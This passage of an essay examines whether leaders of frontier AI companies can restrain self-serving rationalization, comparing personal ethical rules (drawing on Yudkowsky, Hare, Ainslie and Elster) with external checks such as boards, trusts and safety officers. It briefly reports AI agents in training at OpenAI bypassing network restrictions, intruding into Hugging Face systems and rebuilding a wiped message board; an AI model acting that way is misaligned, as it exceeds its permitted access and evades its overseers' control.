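# Institutional checks and personal self-binding for the leaders of frontier AI companies

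## Why the judgement of AI company leaders is in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Inside each company, a few people decide which systems to train, when to release them and whether to pause.

Critics have asked whether anyone should hold that much discretion, and so have some of the people who hold it. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates expects history to be "stunned" by the authority of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’* (2026). Altman himself fears that control of AI could end up in too few hands, according to Wheatley's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology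 as easily as a single company could. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes him, objects that nobody voted on whether to build such systems and that Amodei has in effect decided for everyone else.

Even a leader with good intentions may talk himself into decisions that serve his own power while believing that they serve humanity. If that happens, a rule he has set for himself might restrain him, or other people might need the means to stop him.

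### Who decides

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. Shareholders normally elect the board. A company can issue several classes of shares, some with many votes and some with none, so that founders keep control while other people own most of the business. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend its money on a stated purpose. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. In a trust, trustees hold property, such as voting shares, for a purpose or for other people.

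OpenAI combines two of these forms. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. These terms come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

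Decisions about particular AI models fall to the following people:

- At OpenAI, where Altman is chief executive, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described that policy as the foundation of its approach.
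- At Anthropic, Amodei as chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the safety policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides that the board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the risk report beforehand if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.
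- Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind. It is part of Google, so Google's chief executive and the board of the parent company, Alphabet, stand above him.
- Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta and holds a majority of its shareholder votes.
- Elon Musk leads xAI, which now belongs to his company SpaceX and also goes by the name SpaceXAI.

A job title shows who can decide, but not whom that person must consult first. The written procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic are more informative. Under both, executives ordinarily decide while directors observe. Even these procedures are vague by the standard of *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which calls for every company to name the person responsible for a decision, rather than a committee or an office.

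### Why this discretion is unusual

Chief executives in every industry take risks with other people's money and sometimes with their safety, but the possible harm from AI is larger. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording alone is weak evidence. But Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic and leads a safety research team there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent, though this is one insider's guess.

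Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence. Anthropic, for example, publishes its risk reports with redactions and promises the full versions to at least 200 of its employees. Insiders can also misread what they see. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in training and testing at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

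Rivalry also weakens the companies' safety rules. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI changed its policy in April 2025 so that it could consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Its earlier ceiling was "medium risk". Anthropic used to promise that it would bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever others did. It has since dropped that promise, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* (Sharma and Monalisa) describes how each company can regard itself as responsible even when the race as a whole is irresponsible.

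A pause is also expensive. Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

The leaders' own fortunes also put their judgement in question. Amodei kept about 237 million shares and share rights after the listing (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), which made his stake worth roughly $21 billion. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of his or her equity, which would leave Amodei about $4 billion. The pledge, if kept, weakens money as a motive but does little to weaken the motive of control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*,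 notes that a co-founder could give away 98 per cent of the shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote. Anthropic is not a special case. SpaceX sold shares in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, and OpenAI had by then filed confidentially for its own listing (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

### Self-serving rationalization

Self-serving rationalization is sincere reasoning that arrives at the conclusion that benefits the reasoner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, described a mechanism for it in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggests that people may have evolved to do certain things that they believe are for the group's sake but that in fact benefit themselves. His example is a revolutionary who believes he is morally better than the corrupt rulers, takes their place and ends up behaving as they did, without ever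 having planned to.

Yudkowsky argues that people run on "corrupted hardware", so a person's impression that his taking power would benefit everyone is poor evidence that it would. The person cannot feel the difference between this impression and a fact, so he will insist that it is true even when told that it only seems so. Yudkowsky's essay rests on an evolutionary conjecture and offers no measurements, though psychologists have studied such biases in experiments.

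Rationalization is easy to confuse with lying, honest error and plain ambition. A liar knows that his stated reason is not his real one, whereas a rationalizing leader believes what he says. Honest errors hurt a leader about as often as they help him, but a rationalizing leader's errors tend to help him. A plainly ambitious leader knows that he wants power, and people around him can take that into account. One rough test for rationalization is whether the leader would reject the same argument from a rival. If he would, and no fact about the rival explains why, he probably accepts the argument because it benefits him.

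A single case rarely shows whether a company's judgement is sound. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own safety policy and disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy changes that the delay had produced better tests. The company then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The lapse was tiny and the reason is plausible, but the company did miss a deadline, loosen the rule, and cite the quality of its safety work as the reason. A reader cannot tell from this whether the reason was correct or merely convenient, and the people who wrote it may not have been able to either.

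### A shortened safety test

Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks investors to imagine a chief executive who faces a launch delay. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees a hole in the quarter. Add a conviction to that scene. The chief executive believes that only his company deserves trust with very powerful AI, and so it must arrive first. His staff have planned twelve weeks of safety tests. He hears that a rival may be ready in eight, and he cuts the tests to four. His reasoning runs like this:

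1. If his company does not build the system, another will.
2. Whoever arrives first gains lasting influence, and only his company would use it well.
3. The full test would let a rival arrive first.
4. The eight cancelled weeks would have turned up nothing serious.

He may believe every line. Line 1 is probably the soundest, since several companies really are competing, but it rules out the options that would require the most sacrifice from him, such as not building the system or working for a pause that binds everyone. In line 2 he compares his own intentions, which he knows directly, with his rivals' conduct, which he knows from news reports and gossip. This comparison flatters him even if he is honest. A rival chief executive makes the same comparison and reaches the opposite conclusion, so at least one of them is wrong.

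Line 3 depends on a rumour about a release date, and someone who already feels hurried will easily believe such a rumour. Line 4 is a guess about what tests would find, made before anyone has run them, though the point of testing is to find what the staff do not expect. Four weeks without a problem are some evidence of safety, but a leader has to judge how strong that evidence is, and he may decide based on what he wants to be true.

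A little wishful thinking at each step of an argument can greatly inflate confidence in the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral observer gives each of the four steps a 70 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. If wishful thinking leads the chief executive to give each step 85 per cent instead, his estimate for all four is 0.85⁴, or about 52 per cent.

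He may still be right, since the shorter test might be the safer choice if the rival really is reckless. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone, and its policy requires approval from the board and the trust when comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision. On paper, this gives the chief executive a second opinion when one is most needed.

### The argument for a constraint

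The general case goes as follows:

1. Leaders of frontier AI companies decide questions on which their own power, wealth and standing depend.
2. On such questions, people's judgement leans towards whatever benefits them.
3. They cannot see the lean, so thinking harder does not reliably remove it.
4. Some of the resulting errors are irreversible.
5. Therefore something other than the leader's case-by-case judgement must constrain these decisions.

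Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 needs the most evidence, and we cannot tell from a tendency in people generally how strong it is in five or ten particular people. Other motives can push the opposite way. A leader who dreads blame for a disaster, for example, may wait too long. The right rule depends on the direction of the error. Yudkowsky imagines minds that overestimate the harm their self-interested acts do to others, and he concludes that they would need the reverse rule, telling them to help themselves more often.

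Premise 3 can hold even though Altman and Amodei plainly know that concentrated power is dangerous, because a person can know about a bias in general without knowing which of their current judgements it has distorted.

Premise 4 holds for only some decisions. A company can often withdraw a model or restrict access to it, but the correction does not always last. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that when OpenAI wiped the message board its misbehaving agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. They add that control over an irreversible decision is useful only before the point of no return, so a constraint has to be in place in advance.

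The argument also assumes that the constraint would do less harm than the errors it prevents. A rule can forbid the right action. Directors can be ignorant or timid, or have interests of their own, and a company that holds back may lose its position to a competitor that does not. The argument is therefore much stronger for the few decisions that could end in disaster than for ordinary product launches.

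### Who enforces it

One remedy is an ethical injunction, a rule against certain acts that a person keeps even when breaking it seems justified. Yudkowsky's example is a rule that, for the good of the tribe, a person should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The chief executive in the earlier example might resolve never to shorten a safety test once it has begun. The other remedy is an external check, a person or body with the information, authority and independence to stop a leader's decision. His company could have a safety officer who can block the release and whom he cannot overrule or dismiss.

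A leader can self-bind, or act now to limit his own later choices, either by personal resolve or by setting up an arrangement that others enforce. Anthropic, for example, created the trust that now elects most of its board. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for AI regulation in 2026, and that they agree on independent testing. However, a leader who proposes a check has not yet submitted to it.

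The remedies differ in who enforces the constraint. A chief executive bound by his own injunction has to recognise that it applies to the case at hand just when his reasoning tells him that the case is an exception. Under an external check, someone else decides, so the check depends on whether that person knows enough to refuse and can enforce the refusal.

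## Rules that leaders set for themselves

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people can keep a personal rule despite a persuasive reason to break it if they learn to treat such reasons as a warning sign.

### The ethical injunction

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky starts from a known bias, describes the behaviour it produces, and forbids that behaviour. His rule against cheating to seize power makes no exception for cases where the benefit is real, because a biased person will think his own case is one of them.

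He generalised the idea later that month in *Ethical Injunctions*. His example is that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake. He accepts that real exceptions may exist, and compares them to winning lottery tickets. Some tickets do win, but nobody is justified in buying one because they believe it will win.

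To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that deceiving the board would be right on one occasion in 1,000. A chief executive always recognises that occasion, but on 5 per cent of the others he wrongly convinces himself that deception is right. Over 1,000 occasions he will feel convinced about 51 times and be right once, so however strong his conviction feels, it has about a 2 per cent chance of being correct. If deception were right on one occasion in ten, he would be correct about 100 times out of 145, and when a flat ban stopped him, he would usually have been right. Flat bans therefore suit acts that are hardly ever justified, and would be a poor way to run most of a business.

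Yudkowsky's second argument concerns "black swan bets", acts that usually turn out well but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person deciding never considered. Suppose that each small lie to a regulator gains a company 1 unit but carries a 1 per cent chance of a scandal that loses it 1,000. On average, each lie loses about 9 units (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000). Yet there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the first fifty lies all succeed, and the leader may then take those successes as proof of his good judgement. From a rule based on many people's experience, he can learn of a danger he has not yet met in his own career.

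This second argument would apply even to a completely selfless leader, but it depends on a historical record of similar acts. There is plenty of historical evidence about lying and seizing power, but very little about releasing frontier AI systems. A leader deciding whether to release one can therefore claim that the unforeseen disaster will come from holding back.

Yudkowsky argues that a leader who knows all this still can't safely redo the calculation, even if he discounts his own conviction and allows for unforeseen disasters before deciding whether to go ahead. The same biased mind would be making those adjustments, and Yudkowsky asks, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He compares the injunction to programming an AI system to shut down as soon as it decides to deceive its programmers, with no second chance to work out whether deception is right. He also has the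 impression, from people he has argued with, that those who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for laxer rules. If they were only correcting mistakes, some of them should argue for stricter ones. He offers no count to support this impression.

Yudkowsky leaves room for a person to change his rules. He says that he has had to make his own ethics stricter than what he was taught, and he doubts that any injunction should bind a person in every possible state of knowledge. He is firmer that nobody should wait until he is tempted before asking whether he is wiser than his rules. A chief executive could follow this advice by reviewing his rules once a year and delaying any changes until he has made the decisions already before him.

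### Hare, rule consequentialism and Ainslie

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone in the particular case. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) imagines an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who needs only critical thinking, and a "prole" who cannot do it at all. Real people are a mixture of the two, and they need firm principles partly because, under stress, they "cook" their critical thinking to suit their own interests.

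Hare compares following a moral principle to wearing a seat belt. Suppose a belt reduces the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increases it in 5 per cent. A sensible driver wears it every time, although doing so will occasionally be the wrong choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes the good that would come from acting on a principle from the good that would come from intending to act on it. In its example, a rule permitting adultery when a marriage is already failing might work better than a flat ban if everyone applied it correctly, but would work worse among people with "a talent for false rationalization". A rule that allowed a chief executive to shorten a safety test only when a rival was truly reckless would have the same weakness.

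Hare is more permissive than Yudkowsky. He allows a person to override a principle and feel uneasy about it afterwards, and he says philosophy cannot settle when to do so, because that depends on how far each person can trust himself. This doesn't help a leader whose view of himself may be part of the problem. Yudkowsky tells such a leader to decide in advance, for certain acts, whether he may override the principle.

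The philosophers Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie found a difficulty with Hare's proposal. Someone who regards his rule as merely a useful device will remember this when he is tempted, and the rule may then no longer restrain him. Hare answered that a military commander can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the general principles of war all at once. That answer works for a commander whose aim stays fixed, but it is less reassuring about a leader whose aim has shifted without his noticing. Yudkowsky's proposal has the same difficulty, since he describes his own rule as "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up".

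Rule consequentialism is the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) distinguishes this from the more modest view that people should use such rules when they decide what to do. Even philosophers who judge each act by its own results mostly accept the modest view, because people often lack the necessary information, or getting it would take more effort than the decision is worth. People also make mistakes, especially when they are biased or in a hurry.

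A full rule consequentialist would say that a leader who breaks a good rule acts wrongly even if the result is better. Yudkowsky says only that the leader cannot know that breaking the rule will lead to a better result. Rule consequentialists also look for the code that would be best for a whole society to accept, whereas an injunction can address one person's temptations, so the head of a frontier AI company may need rules that would be pointless for anyone else.

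Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism includes a clause that overrides the other rules when this is necessary to prevent disaster. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* examines whether that clause is too vague. The clause would rarely matter in ordinary life, but a frontier AI leader can describe a release, a pause or a race against a rival as an attempt to prevent disaster. The exception could then apply so often that the rules no longer constrain him.

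The American psychiatrist George Ainslie became interested in personal rules through studying impulses and addiction. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argued that people discount delayed rewards very steeply when a smaller reward is near, so they plan to wait for the larger one and then change their minds. In a simple version of his formula, a reward of size A delayed by D days feels worth A/(1 + D).

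Suppose a person can have 10 today or 18 tomorrow. The 10 feels worth 10 and the 18 feels worth 9, so he takes the 10. A day earlier, they felt worth 5 and 6, and he intended to wait. Now suppose he faces this choice three days in a row and believes that whatever he does today he will do every time. Taking the 10 every time feels worth 10 + 5 + 3.3, or 18.3. Waiting every time feels worth 9 + 6 + 4.5, or 19.5, so he waits.

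The rule works only because he sees today's choice as a precedent. If he can tell himself that today is a special case, he leaves the other two days out of the sum and goes back to comparing 10 with 9. This is why Ainslie valued bright lines, boundaries so distinct that a person cannot easily shift them. "No alcohol" is a brighter line than "not too much alcohol".

Ainslie's drinker usually regrets giving in, whereas a leader who has rationalized a decision may be proud of it for life. But both look for reasons to treat the present case as an exception, and a clear rule leaves them fewer.

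### Three cases

**"Never lie to the board"** is a rule with a clear boundary. If a director asks whether the safety team objected to a release, and the chief executive says it did not when it did, he can hardly avoid noticing that he has broken the rule. Yudkowsky points out in *Ethical Injunctions* that a liar has to protect a lie from every truth that threatens it, so the first lie is likely to require others. The rule also helps the directors, who cannot stop a decision they do not know about.

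A chief executive who follows a rule against lying to the board can still mislead it. He might say that the safety team signed the release form but leave out that it signed under protest. He might also arrange the meeting so that nobody asks. A better rule would be to tell the board whenever the safety team objects to a release, even if nobody asks. This is almost as clear as a rule against lying, and it also covers omissions.

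The rule "never seize undue power" does not define which power is undue. Suppose a founder who has adopted it asks for extra votes per share to keep out short-term investors. A year later he asks for the right to fill empty board seats, because the search for directors has been slow. Then he removes a director who has leaked documents. Each step has a respectable reason, and none looks undue to him. To apply the rule, he has to judge whether he deserves the power, and he has reason to distrust his own judgement on that.

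Leaders could replace a vague rule with specific ones, such as never acquiring the power to remove the directors who can dismiss them. However, a specific rule will sometimes forbid something harmless, and it will miss routes to power that nobody thought of. A founder could follow the rule about directors and still give himself sole access to his company's strongest AI system. Specific rules therefore work best against dangers that people already know about.

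A chief executive who has resolved never to shorten a safety test once it has begun may face a real emergency. For example, in week four of a twelve-week test, criminals begin shutting down hospitals through a software flaw, and only the model being tested has found a way to repair it. Patients will die if the hospitals wait the remaining eight weeks. If all this is true, it would be wrong to delay the repair to keep the rule.

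Yudkowsky discusses a hard historical case. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded the ferry *Hydro* to sink a shipment of heavy water bound for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman discovered them but agreed to keep quiet because he believed they were fleeing the Gestapo. They decided not to warn him, and eighteen people died in the sinking. Yudkowsky says that he "can't say a word against it", although his own example of an injunction forbids murdering an innocent person who has helped you. He adds that Germany very likely would not have got the bomb anyway, so the exception may have been less necessary than it looked.

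Hare would let people set their usual principles aside in some cases. *Two-level utilitarianism* quotes his view that critical thinking is needed when there is "something highly unusual about the case". This exception is hard to apply to the head of a frontier AI company, who can say this about almost any week, often truthfully.

He would do better to check things he cannot simply talk himself into believing, such as whether people outside the company can confirm the emergency and whether the exception would also increase his own power or income. He should also look for a smaller step. In the hospital case, his staff could use the model inside the company to write the repair, send it to the hospitals, and continue the test before any release. That would help the patients without breaking the rule. Yudkowsky complains that people who abandon their ethics rarely look for such alternatives.

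Sometimes no smaller step exists, and then a rigid rule fails. Hare's seat belt argument shows that a few failures can be worth accepting, but he also says we must weigh how bad the failures are as well as how often they occur. With frontier AI, a single failure could be very bad. The chief executive could let someone else decide when an exception applies, but he would then no longer be relying on a personal rule alone.

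### The subject of the rule is also its judge

The most serious objection to personal rules is that the person whose judgement is in doubt also interprets the rule. He decides what the words mean and which facts matter, and he relies on his own memory of what happened last time. In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled self-regulation and found that it is limited by "opportunistic distortions of memory or attribution". A chief executive who cut a test short last year might remember it as having finished early, or come to believe that his staff had suggested the cut.

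Ainslie's bright lines are a partial answer. The chief executive can write the rule down while he is calm and include examples of what would break it. This makes the rule harder to reinterpret, but he still controls much of the information about whether he has followed it. If he decides that the last eight weeks of work were "monitoring" and not part of the test, he can drop them and still say that he did not shorten the test.

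Other people also cannot see whether a leader is keeping a private rule, and they may not even know that the rule exists. If he runs a full test, they do not know whether he resisted temptation or never felt any. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In the month of the collapse, widely read posts on the movement's forum linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a fourteen-year-old essay that many in the movement already knew. It is unclear whether Bankman-Fried ever accepted its advice, and his donors, customers and colleagues could not have checked.

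Defenders of personal rules can reply that the rules were never meant to reassure outsiders. A private rule can govern conversations that no director hears and influence which plans a leader considers, and no board can supervise all of that. This is a good reason for a leader to adopt such rules, though it gives outsiders little reason to trust the leader.

The people who most need an injunction may also be the least likely to adopt one. Founders raise money and recruit staff by being confident about things that most people doubt, so those who lead frontier AI companies are probably more self-assured than average. This is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence about these particular leaders. If it is right, it is a particular problem for Hare, since very confident people will tend to place themselves near the archangel. Yudkowsky's version is somewhat less demanding. A leader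 only needs to have been doubtful once, when he made the rule, and to be stubborn afterwards, as confident people can be. But he also has to recognize when the rule applies, and confidence does not help him do so.

Experiments can test how well moral reminders work in practice, and a personal rule can be compared numerically with an outside reviewer. Even without those results, the objections suggest that a personal rule works best when it is narrow, when the leader wrote it before the temptation arose, and when breaking it would leave evidence.

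### Resolve, vows and ropes

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs to be freed. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the story to distinguish two ways of controlling one's later conduct. One is to make a resolution, as Ulysses could have done by deciding not to steer towards the song. The other is to set up an external constraint that holds even after one changes one's mind, as Ulysses did. Elster calls only the second "binding oneself". A board that can block a release is closer to this kind of constraint than an ethical injunction, which is a resolution.

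When Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, the rope worked only because his crew ignored his signals to free him. He had stopped their ears with wax so they could not hear the Sirens' song. A chief executive may set up a safety committee and give it the power to stop him, but if he can replace its members or instruct them to reconsider, he can still remove the constraint.

A public vow binds a leader more than a private resolution but less than a constraint he cannot break. If a chief executive announces that he will never shorten a safety test, employees and journalists can compare his conduct with his words, and he may lose staff, customers and the trust of regulators if he breaks the promise. The vow can also help before anyone tests it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule consequentialism notes that people may find it hard to trust one another if everyone breaks promises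 whenever they have convinced themselves that this is for the best. Philosophers disagree about how far trust would break down, but an employee deciding whether to report a safety problem would reasonably care whether her chief executive treats his promises this way.

A pledge is much more useful if other people can check whether it has been kept. Anthropic's co-founders, for instance, pledged a percentage of their equity, so outsiders can check whether they kept the pledge if the founders publish their gifts. If they had promised to be "generous", hardly any behaviour would have counted as a breach. Companies' safety promises are also much more useful if outsiders can check them, but they raise the further problem of who may rewrite them.

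A vow may fail to constrain a leader. He may break it without anyone finding out, and people who profited from the breach may prefer to forgive him. Even severe damage to his reputation comes after the decision, which is too late if the decision was irreversible. He may also have attached an escape clause. In the discussion of *Seq Rerun Prices or Bindings*, MinibearRex's post about a follow-up essay by Yudkowsky, one reader objected to adding "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid" to every promise, because it would make oaths too weak.

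The follow-up essay, *Prices or Bindings?*, asks whether ethical rules are only a strong deterrent or actually binding. Concern for reputation is a deterrent that may be enough to stop a leader from lying about quarterly sales. It is less likely to stop someone who believes that humanity's future depends on his company arriving first, because he can regard the loss of his good name as a noble sacrifice.

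Elster had treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, like Ulysses tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he revised this view, concluding that framers mostly try to bind other people, such as political opponents and later generations. He credited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that in politics people want to bind others and never themselves.

A company's founding documents can restrict other people while being presented as limits on the founder. For example, a founder might create a trust to protect the company's mission from investors, ban future chief executives from selling the company, and describe both as limits on his own power. These rules may still be good, since investors and successors can do harm too. But they bind the founder only if they take away decisions he could make before, and if he cannot regain those powers without someone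 else's consent.

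## What makes an outside check work, and how it compares with a personal rule

A founder who gives up a decision has to give it to someone who can refuse him and enforce the refusal.

The reason for involving a second person is an old legal principle. In *Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay supporting the proposed American constitution, James Madison wrote that "no man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause". He reasoned that a personal stake is sure to distort a judge's view of the case and may well make him dishonest. Madison thought the principle applied even more strongly to groups. A board whose members all stand to gain from a release is judging its own case, however many members it has.

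### The conditions of a check

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. These people need the information, authority and independence that any external check requires, as well as time and something to lose if they stay silent. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies reviewing more of their decisions. But their conditions closely match those that governance scholars had already worked out for other industries.

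Take the chief executive who cuts a twelve-week safety test to four weeks, and suppose that his company has a safety officer who is meant to be able to stop him. She could fail in several ways:

- She never learns that the staff planned twelve weeks, because she sees only his summary.
- She learns of it and objects, but she can only advise, and he releases the model anyway.
- She has the power to block the release, but he sets her pay and can dismiss her.
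- She receives the test results the evening before the launch.
- She has everything she needs, but a refusal would start a quarrel and an approval will cost her nothing, so she approves.

Advisory bodies often lack authority. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the case of Axon, which makes Tasers. Axon had had an AI ethics board for three years when it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned. A public resignation can embarrass a company, but a member can resign only once, and the company then has one fewer internal critic.

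The best-known account of independence is *The Federalist No. 51* (February 1788), probably also by Madison, according to Founders Online. It argues that the members of each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. It makes an exception for judges because they need special qualifications, which makes choosing them well more important, and because they hold office permanently and so soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. By the same reasoning, a founder could choose a trustee without much harm if he could never remove her or refuse to reappoint her.

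Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. They test a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire her and who pays her pension. Who pays does matter in practice. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the factories they audited could no longer choose and pay them.

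A guardian also needs a reason to use her power. Madison wanted officials to have "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist one another. A senator doesn't have to be unusually public-spirited to defend the powers of the Senate, because he is also defending his own importance. A part-time trustee of an AI company may have much weaker motives. She angers people she knows if she blocks a release, and if she lets a dangerous one through, few people may ever learn that she could have stopped it.

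Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore record who overrode each warning. They also warn that people who fear blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge a guardian on whether she responded properly to the warning, not on the outcome.

Of the conditions for an effective outside check, time is the hardest to meet in frontier AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long it took to build a system and how long an independent team took to check it, and to commit in advance to the checks it must finish before the next step. Someone still has to decide when a check is finished, and a leader in a hurry would want to make that decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the supervisor measure both times.

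Even a guardian who meets all these conditions may not act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years. FINMA used many of its broad powers over the bank but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. They therefore treat a power to stop as unproven until someone has used or tested it. They also think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number stopped, because a good check often works before anyone has to forbid anything.

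### Formal and real authority

A board can have every legal power over a chief executive and still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and attributes the gap between them to differences in what people know.

In their model, a board and a chief executive both investigate possible projects. The board has probability E of learning enough to choose, and the chief executive has probability e. When the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best. When only the chief executive is informed, he proposes his own favourite and the board approves it, because his choice is usually tolerable and an uninformed choice by the board might be much worse. The board therefore decides a share E of the cases and he decides a share (1 − E)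 × e. With illustrative values of 20 per cent for E and 90 per cent for e, he effectively decides 72 per cent of the cases, although the board holds formal authority in all of them.

Directors can have good reasons not to investigate. Suppose that the board's favourite project is worth 10 to it and the leader's favourite is worth 5 to it on average. If the board never investigates and gets the leader's favourite 90 per cent of the time, it can expect 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. If it investigates and is informed 20 per cent of the time, it can expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 5, or 5.6, a gain of 1.1. If the leader's favourite were worth 9 to the board, the gain would be only about 0.4. The more closely directors believe the leader's aims match theirs, the less reason they have to investigate. If they are wrong, they will not find out by approving the leader's proposals.

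Several ordinary circumstances shift real authority towards the chief executive. Directors may have too much to oversee, or a decision may be too urgent for a proper investigation. When several overseers share the benefit of an investigation, each may leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole add that directors who get involved only after the documents arrive usually have to approve the annual report as it stands.

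The chief executive also influences how much the board learns. In the model, he can make the board's investigation easier by sharing what he knows, but he does so only if their aims are close enough that an informed board would probably choose something that suits him. A board that depends on him for information will therefore get the least when it most needs to intervene. Aghion and Tirole's chief executive withholds information deliberately, but one who rationalizes could withhold it in good faith, for example by leaving out the safety team's objection because he considers it minor.

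Schuett and colleagues note that many directors work part-time and rely on management for their information. They recommend giving directors an independent ally inside the company, such as an internal audit team. In an AI company, a safety officer could do this job if she reported to the board without going through the chief executive.

The timing of a review also matters. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate acts without asking and his superior can reverse the decision later at some cost. The superior will then step in only when the harm exceeds that cost. A later review is little use once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall the copies.

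Checking also has drawbacks. In the model, a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. If an AI company's board reviewed everything, it would discourage useful work, including safety work, and would probably be too busy to review anything well.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can compare a personal rule with a reviewer. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for the heads of AI companies.

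Consider only the cases in which breaking a certain rule seems right to the leader. In 5 per cent of them he is correct, and these are the genuine cases. Breaking the rule in a genuine case gains 10, and breaking it in a false one costs 4. Keeping the rule counts as 0. If he always acts on his own judgement, the average result per case is:

0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 4 = 0.5 − 3.8 = −3.3

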